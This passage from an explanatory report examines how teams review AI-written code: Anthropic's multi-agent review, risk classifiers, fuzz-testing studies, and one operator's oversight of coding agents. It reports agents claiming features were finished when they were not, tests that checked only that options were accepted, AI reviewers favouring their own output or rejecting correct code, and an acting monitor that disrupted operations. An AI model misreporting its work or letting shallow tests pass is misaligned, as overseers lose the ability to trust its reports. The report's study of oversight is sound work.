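
| Lines per week | Hours to read them once | Hours per developer | Share the team can read in ten hours |
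|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10 | 1 | 100% |
| 15,000 | 30 | 3 | 33% |
| 50,000 | 100 | 10 | 10% |

The middle row is plausible. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, code output per engineer at the company tripled in a year. If a rule requires both the author and a colleague to read the agent's code, the hours in every row double, and in the bottom row each developer spends half of a 40-hour week reading. Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, cite a practitioner whose weekly commits had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. At 500 lines an hour, a week of that person's code would take 20 to 40 hours to read.

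The calculation exaggerates the problem by treating all lines alike. A thousand lines of routine test data need less attention than fifty lines of payment code. *Human Oversight and Overload* (Gəruslu, 2026) suggests asking AI for small, well-defined pieces of work because review effort grows faster than the size and vagueness of the request. This is plausible but rests mainly on practitioners' opinions.

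### How Anthropic reviews code written by Claude

*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) states that Claude writes about 90% of the code for Anthropic's Claude Code and that machines now do most of the reading. Before anyone opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reviews the change without seeing the conversation that produced it. After that, several agents look for bugs in parallel and others vote on whether each finding is real. A separate security review follows, and unresolved findings from either review block the merge.

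A classifier then estimates the risk and determines whether the change needs approval from two people, one or none. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. Staff use new features before the public does, and the team can quickly switch features off or undo a merge. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author. This requirement is much weaker than Selenium's, although Selenium has no control over who contributes.

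Between June and September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging, but the total number of reverts may still have risen. If a team goes from reverting 5% of 1,000 changes to reverting 3% of 2,000, the share falls by 40% but the number of reverts rises from 50 to 60. Counting reverts also misses faults that nobody has noticed and those that the team fixed with a new change. If the average change got smaller or simpler over the summer, the share would have fallen even without better review.

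Anthropic is more cautious in its advice to others than in its own work. When it released its AI reviewer to customers, it said the tool wouldn't approve pull requests because "that's still a human call". Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* tells customers to require approval from a code owner, the person responsible for that part of the code. Anthropic's own team may be justified in being less cautious because it has more practice with the tools and can undo its mistakes quickly.

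Sorting changes by risk makes sense if the sorting is reliable. CodeRabbit's chief executive told Kerner that most of the company's own low-risk changes ship without human review, and that changes to payments, permissions, database structures and shared interfaces should go to an engineer who owns that area. But 68% of LeadDev's respondents said reviewers didn't consistently know which changes needed closer scrutiny. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) attributes this partly to the fact that a language model's shaky guesses look as confident as its routine lines, and reviewers can't draw on what they know about a colleague's strengths. JetBrains and researchers at Lund University propose review tools that show the risk of each segment of a change. They developed the idea with 17 practitioners and surveyed another 43 people, but this doesn't show that such tools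 would help reviewers find more faults.

A team could test a risk classifier by having people review a random sample of the changes it had allowed to skip human review. If the reviewers found serious faults, the team would know that the standard for skipping review was too low.

### What AI reviewers catch and miss

AI reviewers don't get tired, and they can read every change. At Anthropic, the share of pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced its AI reviewer, though these figures don't measure how many of the comments were right. In interviews by GitHub, developers who ran an AI review before opening a pull request often cut the later back-and-forth by about a third, mostly by fixing trivial problems such as missing tests.

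The main worry is that an AI reviewer may share the weaknesses of the AI that wrote the code. In the blog post *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) points out that every AI reviewer in Anthropic's process is Claude. In paddo's own logs, a second model, sometimes from a different company, reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them.

The logs don't show whether switching models helped find the bugs, because a second review by Claude might have found some of the same ones. They also come from one developer, and there is no count of how often Claude found bugs that the other model had missed.

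Research on other kinds of work gives some reason for concern. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees. The tasks in this series include graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026), so the finding isn't specifically about code review. Models can also be biased towards their own output. *When AI Grades AI* (Tech Times, 2026) describes a study of 20 models in which greater capability didn't reduce this bias and sometimes made it worse. If the bias carries over to code review, an AI reviewer might favour an agent's version of a function over a colleague's better one.

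AI reviewers also reject correct code. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty solution, and asked whether the code met the written requirement. The models often rejected the correct solutions, and did so more when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. Unlike current reviewing agents, these older models, such as GPT-4o, couldn't run the code. Jin and Chen suggest testing both the original code and the proposed fix before acting on an objection.

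In LeadDev's survey, 74% of respondents said a person always or usually verified what an AI review tool flagged. This protects a team against false alarms, but checking only what the tool flags doesn't catch the faults it missed.

AI review can also become expensive. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes a pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, with most of the effort spent on code that predated the change.

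### Tests in place of reading

Running a program can reveal faults that neither a person nor an AI would notice by reading it. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, recommends three kinds of test for code written by agents:

- **End-to-end tests** go through a whole task as a user would, such as putting an item in a basket and paying for it.
- **Property tests** start from a statement that should always hold, such as "an account balance never becomes negative". A testing library then generates thousands of inputs to look for an exception.
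- **Differential tests** give the same inputs to an old system and its replacement and compare the results.

Each of these checks has gaps. The rule about balances wouldn't catch a program that pays the wrong person. A differential test needs an old system to compare against, and it treats that system's mistakes as correct unless someone lists them as exceptions.

*A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026) provides the best evidence that thorough testing can make up for reading the code less closely. Shafique and colleagues had Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, write new versions of ten standard Linux programs from their documentation, without looking at or running the originals. They then compared the new programs with the originals using fuzz testing, which feeds a program many random or altered inputs and records when it crashes or hangs.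 Some inputs were purely random, while others came from AFL++, a tool that tracks which parts of a program each input reaches and builds on the inputs that reach new ones.

| Program | Purpose | Failures, human-written | Failures, AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| tnftp | Transfers files | 7 | 1 |
| less | Displays text | 3 | 0 |
| dash | Runs typed commands | 2 | 0 |
| tac | Prints lines in reverse order | 2 | 0 |
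| ptx | Builds word indexes | 2 | 2 |
| make | Builds software | 1 | 0 |
| dc | Calculates | 1 | 1 |
| grep | Searches text | 1 | 1 |
| cat, strings | Print files, find text in files | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **19** | **5** |

The AI version never had more failures than the human one, and in five programs it had fewer. Some of the failures came from libraries that both versions used. Without those, the human code had 13 failures and the AI code had two. Three of the AI code's five total failures were hangs, compared with four of the human code's 19. Shafique and colleagues write that the AI code was more likely to hang, but this is true only as a share of its failures.

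Part of the AI versions' advantage came from supporting fewer features. One odd input crashed the original dash, but the AI version rejected it because it didn't support the combination of features that the input used. The AI-written tnftp avoided one crash because it never switches to the user's character set, which also means it silently discards accented letters typed at its prompt.

### What fuzz testing leaves out

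Fuzz testing as used here counts only crashes and hangs, so a text-search program that quickly printed the wrong lines would get a perfect score, as would a program that let an unauthorized user open a file.

The AI-written `make` shows how large this gap can be. It had passed all of the agents' own tests and more than 20 rounds of AI auditing, yet at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers discovered this by using it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other software packages, and fixing what was missing took about another week. In `less`, the agents had written code that accepted eleven options but did nothing with them. Those options went undetected through four audits and a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed, because some tests checked only that the program accepted an option.

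The audits were still valuable. In tnftp, an agent noticed that a malicious server could send hidden control codes to the user's terminal, a flaw that a human reviewer could easily have missed. Later rounds also caught faults that earlier rounds by the same model had overlooked, so paddo's second model may have succeeded partly because the code was being checked a second time. But the auditors raised false alarms too. One audit of grep led to a needless fix, which was reversed as a result of the next audit.

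These results support reading less of some AI-written code while supervising it just as much. The researchers settled ambiguities in the manuals, tested the programs by hand and didn't accept the agents' claims that features were finished. They also had detailed manuals, existing test suites and the original programs, which they could run when the documentation was unclear. A company adding a new feature usually has none of these. Light reading seems most reasonable for code with a precise specification, independent tests and little potential for harm.

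### Control without reading the code

Ferris and Bonilla studied an operator who had no formal training in software engineering and couldn't have reviewed the code line by line. She used coding agents to build a platform that a healthcare practice relied on for scheduling, payroll and help with notes. The researchers interviewed her twice and compared her account with six months of project records.

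She described each feature and approved the plan before an agent wrote any code. A separate agent reviewed the code, and she tried the feature herself on a private copy of the system. Nothing entered the live system without her approval, and the coding agents had no access to its data. She also decided which lessons from each session the agents would use in later ones. For difficult decisions, she could ask models from several companies the same question without letting them see one another's answers.

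This worked well for things she could see, such as whether a page behaved as she wanted, but less well for things she could judge only from automated reports. Several monitors checked that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without warning. Another report left out checks that hadn't produced a result, which can make a score look much better than it is. If 100 checks should run, ten never do and 88 pass, the report shows 88 out of 90, or 98%, when only 88% passed.

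In the most serious incident, a monitor with the power to act misclassified a long-running job as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations.

The operator responded by having failures recreated on purpose to see whether the relevant test would catch them, much as the Auckland course planted bugs for its students. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers. Ferris and Bonilla compared her checks with established security guidance and found that the checks covered 69 of 84 items. That doesn't show that the platform was secure, and the researchers didn't assess whether it complied with health-privacy law.

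The study had one operator and no comparison, so it can't show that her approach led to fewer faults than ordinary review would have. The agents that built the software and those that routinely reviewed it were all Claude models, so they may have missed the same kinds of faults, and she had no way to detect this.
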